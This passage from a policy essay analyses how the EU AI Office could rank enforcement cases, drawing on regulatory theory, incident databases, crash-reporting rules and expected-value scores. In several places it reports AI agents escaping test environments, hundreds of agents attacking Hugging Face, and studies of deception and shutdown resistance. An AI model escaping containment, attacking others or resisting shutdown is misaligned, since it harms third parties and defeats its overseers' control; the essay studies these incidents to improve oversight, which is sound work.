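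The office then has to choose companies. Black and Baldwin use two imaginary firms to show why starting with the highest risk score can waste money. Millco presents 80 units of risk, has one site and listens to advice. Scatterco presents 90 units, has many sites and is badly organised. Spending £5,000 on Millco would cut its risk to 20 units, while spending the same sum on Scatterco would only cut its risk to 70. The regulator would therefore prevent three times as much risk by choosing Millco.

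However, a regulator that always pursued the most cooperative company would reward the others for being difficult. Black and Baldwin therefore want regulators to record a firm's willingness to change separately from its risk, so that they have to decide openly how much weight to give each. This matters for the AI Office because a small developer may fix a problem after one phone call, while a company with far more capable models contests the request through its lawyers.

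The office then needs a check with a definite answer. For closed tests, it could ask a company to prove that the test environment had no outside connection on a given date. For management, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist of who at a provider should oversee, own, monitor and independently check its systemic risks. An official could work through that checklist without testing a model, but a company could assign every role on paper and still run tests in environments that are not properly closed.

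Measuring the result is harder. If no model escapes in 2027, the plan may have worked, the companies may have improved anyway, or everyone may have been lucky. Slips and trips at work are common enough that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can get some idea of its effect on them by comparing their number with changes in its policy. The AI Office knows of too few escapes to do the same.

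A regulator could look back after a year and compare its scores with what happened. Black and Baldwin report that some regulators who tried this found their staff routinely overrated companies' management and controls by about 30%. One regulator then changed how much weight it gave those ratings. An AI regulator would probably need a similar correction, since it gets much of its information about safeguards from the companies that built them.

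### Three written policies

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2023) has published five principles for choosing its work, which it uses both to select new projects and to decide whether to keep staff on existing ones. The OECD's *Case prioritisation and prosecutorial discretion by competition authorities* (2026) describes how Slovakia's competition authority uses four criteria and Latvia's gives each case points.

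| What the authority asks | United Kingdom | Slovakia | Latvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is at stake? | The benefit of acting, including deterrence; people who most need help may come first | The type of case, with agreements between competitors first, and the importance of the firms | Points for the type of breach, its scale and how long it lasted |
| Does it fit the strategy? | The authority's annual plan and the government's guidance | Part of a case's importance | Not listed |
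| Can the case succeed? | A low chance counts against it, unless the impact could be large | The available evidence, among other things | Whether there is enough information about the breach |
| Could something else solve it? | Another regulator, a private lawsuit or a new law | Other measures that are more effective and deterrent | Other legal remedies |
| Are there enough staff? | Staff needed over the whole project, compared with its benefits | Existing capacity | Not listed |
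| Has the firm done it before? | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| How do the answers combine? | By judgement, case by case | By judgement, with freedom to act outside the criteria | Seven points or more is high priority; below four is low |

All three authorities ask whether there is another way to solve the problem. If the AI Office did the same, a provider's failure to contain its models would rank high as a priority, because no other authority can enforce the duties it breached. A chatbot's misuse of personal data would rank lower, because a data protection authority can deal with it.

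Greece's competition authority goes further than any of them and divides a case's impact by the staff and time it would take. A case with an impact of 60 that needs 20 months of one person's work scores three, so it ranks above a case with an impact of 90 that needs 45 months, which scores two. This is probably the most useful idea here for a small office. But competition authorities can estimate harm from how much prices rose, how much people bought and how long it would have gone on, and nobody has an equally good way to estimate the harm of a model that escapes and gets caught.

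Published criteria are more useful for questioning a regulator's choice of cases than for predicting it. The CMA warns that outsiders cannot use its principles to work out in advance whether it will take a case, but once it has taken one, critics can ask how the case met those principles.

Published priorities don't stop headlines from influencing which cases a regulator pursues either. The CMA counts damage to its reputation among the risks it weighs. The OECD says that an authority can also damage its reputation by not taking a case, and that public concern may be a good reason to investigate a problem nobody understands. An official who wanted to open a case because it was famous could use either document to justify it. An AI regulator could prevent this by not counting publicity when it scores cases.

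Australia's competition authority also publishes a list of matters it is unlikely to pursue, which includes isolated events. An AI regulator should be careful about copying that entry, because one escaped model may reveal a weakness in every test a company runs.

Half of the 30 competition authorities that answered the OECD's survey publish guidelines on how they choose cases. Another six have a policy but do not publish it.

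### Dialogue before formal powers

The AI Office prefers to talk to companies before it uses formal powers against them. In its FAQ, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". In these discussions, officials assess whether a provider is meeting its duties and help it improve. The office began them a year before it had any enforcement powers, and says it will, if anything, hold more of them.

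This resembles the pyramid of responses that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Persuasion is at the bottom, followed by warnings and fines, with the loss of a firm's licence at the top. A regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm won't cooperate, and comes back down when it does. Baldwin and Black call this a "tit for tat" approach in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2007).

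Persuasion works better if the company believes that harsher action could follow. Hampton came across a man who was paid £60,000 to dump toxic waste and fined £30,000. An inspector trying to persuade him to stop would have had little to bargain with. On paper, the AI Office doesn't have this problem, since it can impose very large fines.

The FAQ does not explain when a dialogue counts as having failed, or how the office decides which companies and suspected breaches to take further. The office explained its priorities to the Scientific Panel on 23 November, but the Commission's public account of the meeting leaves them out. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises AI companies, told clients in August that it was difficult to predict how the office would use its powers.

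Outsiders cannot tell whether a regulator's dialogue with a company is productive, so they can easily suspect that it hides inaction. An AI Office official said in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, even through the summary of training data that the Act requires, while some smaller ones had been more forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The duties had by then applied to new models for more than seven months.

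The office had no power to compel anyone until August, and that month it wrote formally to developers that had published no summary. It seems to have moved up the enforcement pyramid as soon as it could. Some developers may also have had no duty to publish yet, since Wilson Sonsini notes that companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. A company that keeps stalling without that extra time will be a better test of whether the office escalates.

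Dialogue can also give a regulator information it wouldn't otherwise see. One of Australia's two financial regulators supervises risky institutions closely but rarely punishes them, while the other relies much more on deterrence. Black and Baldwin repeat an Australian lawyer's joke that firms give the first what it asks for and call their lawyers when they hear from the second. This is only an anecdote, but the AI Office depends on companies to tell it about near misses they don't have to report, so it has reason to worry that relying on deterrence would make them less open.

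### What risk scores miss

Black and Baldwin support planning by risk, but they think its promoters make it sound too easy. They worry most about what they call "model myopia", where staff get used to scoring a fixed list of risks and stop looking for others, partly because nobody gets into trouble for following the list.

The Financial Services Authority, one of the regulators whose methods Hampton endorsed, supervised Britain's banks before the financial crisis of 2007–09. Risk was becoming more concentrated as banks bundled up loans and sold them on, but regulators at the time assumed that this spread the risk and made the system safer. A system for scoring individual firms was poorly suited to detecting the problem. Scoring was only partly to blame, since the government had praised "light touch" regulation and the regulators expected hostility if they reined in the banks.

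An AI Office that wrote its plan in 2025 would surely have listed loss of control, but it might well have left out hundreds of agents attacking another company together during a test.

Scoring by firm also misses small failures that add up. If 200 chatbots each mislead a few vulnerable users, none of their makers will get a high score, though together the chatbots may do more harm than one badly run laboratory. And if companies learn that the office never pursues cases below a certain size, they may assume that smaller violations are allowed, a risk the OECD warns competition authorities about.

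In practice, investigations can also take resources away from planned supervision. According to Black and Baldwin, the HSE used about 60% of its inspection resources to investigate accidents before prosecutions, partly because companies had begun to fight those cases harder. That was more than Britain's safety regulator spent on its planned work, even though Britain had embraced planned supervision more fully than most countries. One or two formal cases against large AI companies could likewise take up most of the time of a unit of 38 people.

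### How to keep a plan honest

Supporters have replies to most of these objections. A regulator can keep some staff free for surprises. The consumer group Which? told the CMA that it needed to be able to change its priorities when new issues emerged. If the AI Office's safety team held back a quarter of its time, it would have the equivalent of nine or ten people for the next incident like the Hugging Face one. That is a lot of people to leave idle in a quiet month, but they could carry out random checks until they were needed.

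Hampton also wanted a small number of random checks to test whether the risk scores were right, despite his rule that there should be no inspection without a reason. A regulator overseeing thousands of shops can pick premises at random, but this would achieve little with about ten leading AI companies, since the office should be in touch with all of them anyway. It would do better to pick the subject at random, for example by choosing one of a company's test runs from the past three months and asking for the complete logs. Black and Baldwin add that random checks reveal new risks only if inspectors put aside their usual list. Inspectors also need somewhere to send what they find. During the financial crisis, Canada's banking regulator set up a committee of supervisors and senior managers to assess risks that were emerging quickly.

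The AI Office could answer the charge of inaction by publishing its reasons for closing a case. France's competition authority has been able to reject complaints as low priorities only since 2021, and it now does so in formal decisions. The AI Office could name the problem, describe what the company changed and say what would make it reopen the case, without revealing how the model works. The OECD notes that people may stop complaining if they expect the authority to reject their complaints, so the office would have to be careful not to discourage reports of similar problems.

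Someone outside the regulator should also check its choices. In 2002 Britain's National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that the Environment Agency was inspecting waste sites too often, including a pet cemetery it visited eight times a year. The agency began to assess risk and cut its inspections by a third, from 125,000 a year to 84,000. The National Audit Office's *Regulatory quality* (2008) later reviewed how five regulators were applying Hampton's ideas. The European Court of Auditors could review the AI Office's choices in a similar way. The Scientific Panel would be a less independent judge, since it helped write the questions the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

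### A triage procedure

Put together, these policies give a procedure that would fit on one page:

1. Check that the office has the power to act and that nobody else is better placed to, as the CMA does.
2. On the day the report arrives, give it points for the harm it describes, as Latvia does, and for the harm the same failure could do next time. Note whether the risk is growing, as Canada's banking regulator does.
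3. For each possible response, estimate how much risk it would remove and divide that by the staff time it needs. This combines Greece's formula with Black and Baldwin's point about Millco.
4. Start with the mildest response that is likely to work, as Ayres and Braithwaite advised, and write down what would make the office move to a stronger one.
5. Set dates for deciding whether to continue. In the OECD's survey, 18 of the 30 authorities had formal decision points of this kind.
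6. When the file closes, publish the reasons, as France's competition authority does in its decisions, and let outside auditors examine a random sample of closed files. The sampling borrows from Hampton and the auditing from the National Audit Office.

Anthropic's breaches, which began with a contractor's mistake, are a good test case because it is less obvious how the office should respond to them than to OpenAI's.

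The first step is difficult because the Commission reads the Act as covering an escape from a test only if it affects the EU market. The office has asked Anthropic about that. If the Act does apply, only the office can use it to make Anthropic supervise its tests better.

For the second step, suppose the office gives up to three points each for the harm so far, the harm the same mistake could do with a stronger model, and the chance that other companies will repeat it. Anthropic's case might get one, three and two, with the last score no lower because Google's model later did much the same thing. A total of six out of nine would justify some action, and the office could have given the first two scores in July, when Anthropic briefed the Commission privately.

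If checking how all ten leading companies supervise their outside testers took ten months of one person's work, and bringing a formal case against Anthropic took 60, the case would have to remove six times as much risk to justify the extra work. It could do so if fear of similar action led the whole industry to improve its habits. But the checks would also reach Google and other companies whose contractors might make the same mistake.

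So the office would probably begin with written questions to Anthropic and checks at the others. It would state in writing that it would open formal proceedings if Anthropic had known the set-up was unsafe, had left out other incidents or had changed nothing since. Anthropic's answers arrived on 24 November, and the office could give itself until mid-January to decide. If it found none of those things, it would close the file and publish what Anthropic had fixed. If it opened proceedings anyway, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it would have to explain which answers had changed its mind.

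## Whether publicised incidents show where the risk is

The four views would lead regulators to pursue different cases, partly because their supporters interpret a famous incident differently. Someone who wants the AI Office to react to incidents sees OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face as the best available evidence of where the danger is. A supporter of planned supervision may reply that it mainly shows whose agents got caught. Who is right depends on how incidents become public and how much anyone can infer from a single one.

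### How incidents become known

Sometimes the company itself announces an incident, as Google did in September, or the victim does, as Hugging Face did in July. Journalists find other incidents. Security researchers look for weaknesses and publish them, often before an attacker has used them. The law also requires companies to report certain incidents, usually in confidence.

The share of AI agent incidents that look harmful depends heavily on how much researchers publish. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents. In 285 of them, someone had disclosed a vulnerability or demonstrated an attack for research, and only five of those involved actual harm. The other 202 were attacks in the wild or failures that no attacker had triggered, and 179 of those involved actual harm. One website, Embrace the Red,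 was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in the paper's main sample, and none of the 75 involved actual harm.

An incident also has to get past six obstacles before it reaches a public database, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass the record on. The database then has to capture the report, and the event has to be judged to be within its scope.

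The losses at each obstacle compound. If one kind of incident has an 80% chance of getting past each obstacle, about one in four gets past all six. If another kind has a 50% chance at each obstacle, only one in 64 does. The first kind will look about 17 times as common as the second, even if both happen equally often.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to be publicised are sudden, dramatic and obviously caused by AI, with English-speaking victims who can attract attention. Their example at the other extreme is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody affected can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the problem.

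Some AI-enabled cyberattacks are easier to see than others. When agents break into a well-known software company, its engineers may notice. But criminals who use a model to attack somebody don't announce it, and few people hear about their failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at large financial firms and concluded that they couldn't tell from the available data. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues combined three public databases in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) and found 3,828 incidents of malicious use. For 1,706 of them, the records named no company that had provided or deployed the AI. A regulator of model providers can't do much about an incident if it doesn't know whose model was involved.

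### What the databases count

The two best-known public databases both depend on the news. Volunteers send articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide which ones describe an incident. Its first entries came largely from a research assistant's Google searches. The database's guidance is to treat its contents as representative of "public incidents" and not of everything that has happened in the industry.

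By mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named people made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions it had received. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, almost all of them through English-language articles. One prolific contributor described ending the search for articles on an incident when new ones added nothing or time ran out. The number of articles on file is therefore a flawed measure of public concern, because it depends partly on how much time that contributor had.

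The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. This is a serious problem for incidents that lead to lawsuits months afterwards.

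Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicide, or failed to discourage it. The number of matches rose nearly tenfold, from eight for 2024 to 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

The same database also missed almost all bad responses. Using figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million such American conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. A bad response is also far less serious than a death. People had begun to raise the subject with chatbots about three times as often, so the chatbots had probably become safer in each conversation even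 though the total number of bad responses rose. Counting news stories could not have revealed either change.

Kumar and colleagues also had to discard duplicates, which made up 115 of their 602 candidate records. To avoid double counting, *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset also built from news, compares details such as the date, place and companies in each pair of similar reports before merging them. This can correct an overcount, but it can't add incidents that no journalist covered.

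*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another public database, were listed in the United States and 5.9% in China. It seems unlikely that Americans suffer eight times as much harm from AI as people in China. The dates are unreliable too. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between when a harm began and the date a database listed for it, among incidents where they knew both. A quarter with many listed incidents may therefore partly reflect harm from an earlier one.

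Even a real rise in coverage is difficult to interpret. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some grow, some fade, and others come and go. A regulator that set its priorities by these themes would be responding to editors' interests as well as to harm.

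Companies could fill many of these gaps from their own records, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders can't analyse incidents that developers keep in internal databases. American companies have to tell investors about important risks in securities filings, yet Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents there. The companies weren't necessarily concealing the rest, since they only have to disclose what matters to their investors. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) consider the lack of robust monitoring and reporting the most notable gap in the field.

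### What changed when crash reports became compulsory

Driving automation provides the clearest example of a regulator that stopped relying on the incidents it happened to hear about. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, which need no human driver to supervise them in the conditions they are designed for, or more limited systems that assist a driver.

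According to Mengesha and colleagues, companies have to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash met one of several conditions. These include someone dying or going to hospital, but also an airbag opening, a car needing towing or enough property damage.

The most obvious change was in the number and kind of incidents NHTSA could see. Its records contain 537 relevant incidents with automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injuries, and very few newspapers would have covered such minor damage. Even allowing for some duplicates, two years of reports on one technology in one country contained about as many incidents as the AI Incident Database had collected on every kind of AI worldwide.

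The reports also came sooner. When NHTSA first published the data in 2022, it said the data were "not comprehensive" but gave the agency immediate information about crashes. Consumer Reports (2026), which tests products for American consumers, supported extending the order for three more years because the reports help NHTSA identify possible safety defects in time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) pointed out that the order was still the only national requirement to report crashes of vehicles with driving automation.

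A more complete crash count is much more useful alongside the number of miles driven. Crashes nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove more than three times as far. By that estimate, the rate fell from more than nine incidents per million miles to about five and a half. The mileage estimate relies on industry figures, and companies may have reported the two years on slightly different terms because an amended version of NHTSA's order took effect in June 2025. Still, the rates would have to be badly wrong for the danger per mile to have increased.

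Even when reporting is mandatory, some companies can report a larger share of their incidents because they know about more of them. NHTSA warns that carmakers differ in how much data their driver-assistance systems record and send back, and that a manufacturer may not know about a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Suppose two carmakers' systems are each involved in 100 crashes. One company receives data automatically and reports 90, while the other waits for its customers to call and reports 20. The first company looks more than four times as dangerous, even though both have obeyed the reporting order.

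Operators of driverless fleets are less likely to miss a crash, because they own the cars. Similarly, an AI developer whose agents escape from a test has records of the escape, though it has to check them. A company whose chatbot harms someone at home is more like a carmaker without crash data, because it may not know about the harm. Compulsory reporting should therefore work better for loss of control during tests than for harm to individual users.

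Europe's high threshold for reporting incidents makes it harder to compare companies' safety. The order gave NHTSA so much data partly because it covers minor crashes. If NHTSA had asked only about deaths, it would have had far too few cases to compare one company with another. The AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and even the Code of Practice sets no deadline for reporting near misses. Mengesha and colleagues add that, under the Act, reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them.

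### Incidents that reveal an unknown hazard

A publicised incident can still matter more to a regulator than the damage it caused would suggest. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation, higher costs and much stronger opposition to nuclear power. In *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) used it to explain what is now often called signal value. A train crash can kill many people without changing how anyone thinks about trains, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can have enormous effects because people take it as a warning of worse to come. Slovic thought it might be worth spending more to prevent such accidents than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify.

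However, Slovic was explaining how the public reacts, and an alarming incident isn't always informative. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, set out to explain why events that experts consider fairly minor often cause great public concern. Availability cascades are one way this can happen. A regulator deciding whether an incident deserves extra weight should ask how much it would change the mind of someone who already knew the field well.

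The Hugging Face attack passes that test. Plenty of experts had worried about a model escaping, but hundreds of agents attacking another company together was new. It raised concerns about every company that runs large numbers of agents, so the natural response is to ask all of them how they would notice and stop something similar. A case against OpenAI alone would do less about that hazard, though it might be justified for other reasons.

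Anthropic's breaches were less informative about what models can do, because giving a test a live internet connection by accident is an ordinary human mistake. They became more informative when Google disclosed something similar in September, because two companies had then had much the same problem within months.

Some of the most informative incidents will never be widely publicised. An engineer who catches an agent trying a new way out of its test environment may learn more than anyone could from the tenth public escape by a known route. Regulators who judged how informative an incident was by the amount of coverage it received would miss the engineer's discovery.

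### What one incident reveals about a company

A regulator can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out roughly how much a publicised incident should change its opinion of a company. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the AI Office initially estimates a 30% chance that a provider's containment is poor, meaning that its agents can get out of tests too easily. In any year, a provider with poor containment has a 20% chance of a publicised incident, while one with adequate containment still has a 5% chance, because careful companies can also be unlucky.

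It helps to imagine 1,000 such providers. Of the 300 with poor containment, 60 have a publicised incident during the year. So do 35 of the 700 with adequate containment. That makes 95 providers in the news, of which 60, or about 63%, have poor containment. The formula does the same thing with probabilities:

P(poor | incident) = (0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.06 ÷ 0.095 ≈ 0.63

The numerator is the probability that a provider has poor containment and has an incident, and the denominator is the probability that any provider has an incident. The estimated probability that this company has poor containment has doubled, which is a good reason to look at it more closely but doesn't prove it, since more than a third of the companies in the news had adequate containment.

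A year without an incident changes the estimate much less than an incident does. Of the 905 companies with no incident, 240 have poor containment and 665 have adequate containment, so the estimated chance that such a company has poor containment falls from 30% to about 27%. An office that investigated only the 95 companies in the news would miss 240 of the 300 with poor containment, the group it most needs to find.

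Now suppose a secretive provider lets the public learn of only one incident in ten. Its chance of a publicised incident falls to 2% if its containment is poor and 0.5% if it is adequate. After a quiet year, the estimated chance that its containment is poor is still almost 30%. Five quiet years in a row would lower it only to about 28%, compared with about 15% for a candid provider, assuming neither changed its models or tests in that time.

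The size of the jump after an incident depends on the assumption that poor containment makes publicised incidents four times as likely, which could easily be wrong. A company that contains its agents badly may also watch them badly, and Virkkunen has said that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If the company with poor containment noticed and disclosed only a quarter of its escapes, its chance of a publicised incident would be 5%, the same as a good company's, and news of an incident would not be evidence of poor containment.

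The chance of an incident also depends on how many tests a company runs. A company with adequate containment that ran four times as many tests as the others would have about a 19% chance of an incident each year, almost as high as a badly run company's. The AI Office therefore needs to know how many agents a company runs, and for how long, just as NHTSA needs to know the number of miles driven to interpret its crash counts.

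A direct check would be much better evidence than a lack of reported incidents. Suppose an inspection of test logs caught 80% of companies with poor containment and wrongly failed 10% of the others. The probability that a company had poor containment would then fall from 30% to about 9% if it passed, and rise to about 77% if it failed. The office would therefore learn more from one inspection of a company with no reported incidents than from waiting five years for one, even if the company were completely candid.

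OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed information that gives the public a reason to look at them more closely. A rival that has disclosed nothing isn't necessarily safer, but if the office follows the news, that rival won't have to answer the same questions. The office could make secrecy less useful by asking all the leading providers how many tests they ran, how many escapes they found and how they looked for them. A company that reports thousands of tests and no escapes should have to explain in some detail how it looked.

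## Whether rare catastrophes can be ranked against frequent harms

Even if the AI Office knew exactly which companies contained their agents badly, it would still have to decide whether to pursue those companies or an image tool that hurts people every week. To compare the two, it needs a common measure.

### A priority score

The triage procedure already divides the risk that a response would remove by the staff time it needs. To compare different kinds of harm, the office can split that risk into three factors:

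priority score = (yearly probability of harm × size of the harm × share that enforcement would prevent) ÷ staff time

For a harm that happens every year, the probability is 100% and the size is the yearly total.

People tend to forget the third factor, which is how much a regulator could do to reduce the risk. Arguments about AI risk mostly concern how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and specialists in a danger often know much more about the danger than about a regulator's options for reducing it. Some standard advice also omits this factor. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), organisations following ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, should rank risks by likelihood and impact and then divide their effort in proportion. An office that did this would put most of its staff on the largest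 risk even if they could do nothing about it.

A hypothetical example shows how the score works. The office has 100 staff-months to spend, or about eight people for a year, and four projects to choose from. The figures are invented, but project A resembles the proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect, and project D resembles the letters about training data that Mondaq described.

| Project | Staff-months | Harm it addresses | Share prevented | Score if catastrophe has a 2% yearly probability | Score at 10% |
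|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pursue one publicised agent breakout | 40 | A possible €20 billion loss | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B. Check containment at all leading providers | 60 | The same €20 billion loss | 12% | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| C. Act on a sexualised-image tool | 25 | €200 million a year | 15% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D. Pursue missing training-data summaries | 20 | €50 million a year | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scores are in millions of euros per staff-month. For B, a 2% chance of losing €20 billion is an expected loss of €400 million a year. Preventing 12% of that saves €48 million, and dividing by 60 staff-months gives 0.8. For C, 15% of €200 million is €30 million, and dividing by 25 staff-months gives 1.2.

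C comes first if the yearly probability of catastrophe is 2%. B overtakes C at 3%, A overtakes C at 4.8%, and B is still first at 10%.

B beats A at every probability only because the shares in the table make each month spent on B 1.6 times as useful as a month spent on A. If one famous case frightened the other companies enough for A to prevent more than 8% of the loss, A would beat B at every probability instead.

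The office can't do part of a project, so it also has to consider which combinations fit into 100 months. At a probability of 2%, the best combination is B and C, which take 85 months and prevent €78 million of harm a year. Adding D would bring the total to 105 months, which is over the limit. Above 3%, A and B prevent more harm than B and C, though they take all 100 months. The true switching point would be slightly higher, because A and B reduce the same risk and some of their benefit would overlap. Below about 0.7%, the best combination is A, C and D. Above that, the best plan includes B with either A or C.

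### Where the probability could come from

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. The experts answered in three rounds and saw each other's anonymous answers between rounds. One of the risks was "dangerous capabilities", which includes cyber offence, deception and models that spread copies of themselves. On average, the experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. If the risk is the same every year, that's about 4.7% or 2.5% a year. B ranks above C at 4.7% but below it at 2.5%.

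It isn't obvious which figure the office should use. The higher one applies if nobody takes new precautions, and the lower one applies if governments and companies do. Those precautions may include the enforcement that the office is trying to value.

Neither figure really fits the example. On the experts' scale, a financial loss is "severe" between $100 million and $10 billion and "catastrophic" above $100 billion, so a €20 billion loss falls between the two. The experts also gave all 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions. Either frequent harms can also become catastrophes, in which case C's score is too low, or this panel gave high estimates for every risk.

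The second explanation is plausible. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They also say the panel's answers agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which for a figure of 3% means anywhere from 0.3% to 30%.

The same survey gives some reason to doubt that B would prevent 12% of the loss. The experts expected everyone's precautions together to cut the risk from dangerous capabilities by about 44%, from 21.5% to 12%. B would have to achieve more than a quarter of that reduction with five people working for a year. If B prevented only 3% of the loss, it wouldn't rank above C until the yearly probability of catastrophe reached 12%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce, which they list as a limitation of the study.

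In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different question for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and the public estimated how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If the risk is the same every year, these come to about 3.9%, 4.8% and 1.7% a year. The office would choose B over C if it used the experts' estimate, but C if it used the public's.

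The experts and superforecasters expected the risk to be a little lower at first. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which lowers the experts' figure for the next few years to roughly 3.3% a year and the superforecasters' to 3.8%. Both figures are still just above the threshold, but if the office valued each life at €10 million, an event that killed 50 people would count as €500 million, a fortieth of the €20 billion in the example. Some forecasters were also thinking of military systems, and the AI Act doesn't cover systems built only for military use.

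Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who took part in a 2023 survey. The researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Before the event, the audience gave a median of about 50% in answer to a similar question, but they had chosen to attend and were not a random sample. The researchers' question also had no end date, so their answers do not give a yearly probability.

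Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) don't try to settle the matter in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. They consider the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control uncertain. They also find it difficult to say how likely a model would have to be to undermine human control before governments should require safeguards, which is close to the question the office faces here. In February they judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to cause a severe loss of control. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes that judgement look a little dated, but it lasted three days and targeted one company, which is far less severe than the situations they had in mind, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

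*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and resistance to shutdown. The reviewers call the evidence "weakly plausible" and stress that this describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the event, so an official can't enter it into the formula as a low probability. The models in those studies also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

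They advise regulators with few staff, including the AI Office, neither to dismiss loss of control nor to take resources from risks with stronger evidence. This seems to support C. But they also warn that dangers with complicated causes will tend to look less well proven even when they are just as serious, partly because nobody can responsibly run a fully realistic test of the worst behaviour. A regulator that demands the same standard of proof for every risk will end up favouring risks with simple causes.

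### What cyber-loss estimates add

Insurers have tried to estimate the cost and probability of cyber catastrophes. In *Lloyds systemic risk scenario reveals global economy exposed to 3.5trn*, the London insurance market Lloyd's describes a hypothetical attack on a major payments system that would cost the world between $2.2 trillion and $16 trillion over five years. The mildest version has a probability of 3.32%.

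It isn't clear what period the 3.32% probability covers. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) describes it as the probability "in the next five years" but also refers to a one-in-30-year event. Such an event has about a 3.3% chance of happening each year. If the 3.32% is for all five years, the yearly chance is only about 0.7%. The yearly chance could therefore be above or below the 3% threshold.

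The scenario isn't specific to AI either, and its loss is roughly 100 times the example's. Lloyd's acknowledges that such attacks "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

Ordinary cybercrime is easier to count. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. Each year's losses are now roughly the size of the catastrophe in the example. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If the office could remove 1% of that $24 billion difference with 60 staff-months, the project would score about 4, the same as B at a 10% probability of catastrophe. These are American losses, and the office may have little influence over most of them. Still, a project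 on cyber offence could score high without agreement on how likely a catastrophe is.

Breaking an attack into steps may produce better estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sets out a method for nine attack scenarios, which starts with the risk when attackers use little or no AI and then estimates how much AI adds. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the added risk for one scenario, and the researchers experimented with using language models to estimate it for the rest. This method could also help officials judge how much a safeguard would help, because they could see which step it would interrupt. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, also covers both the danger and what might reduce it.

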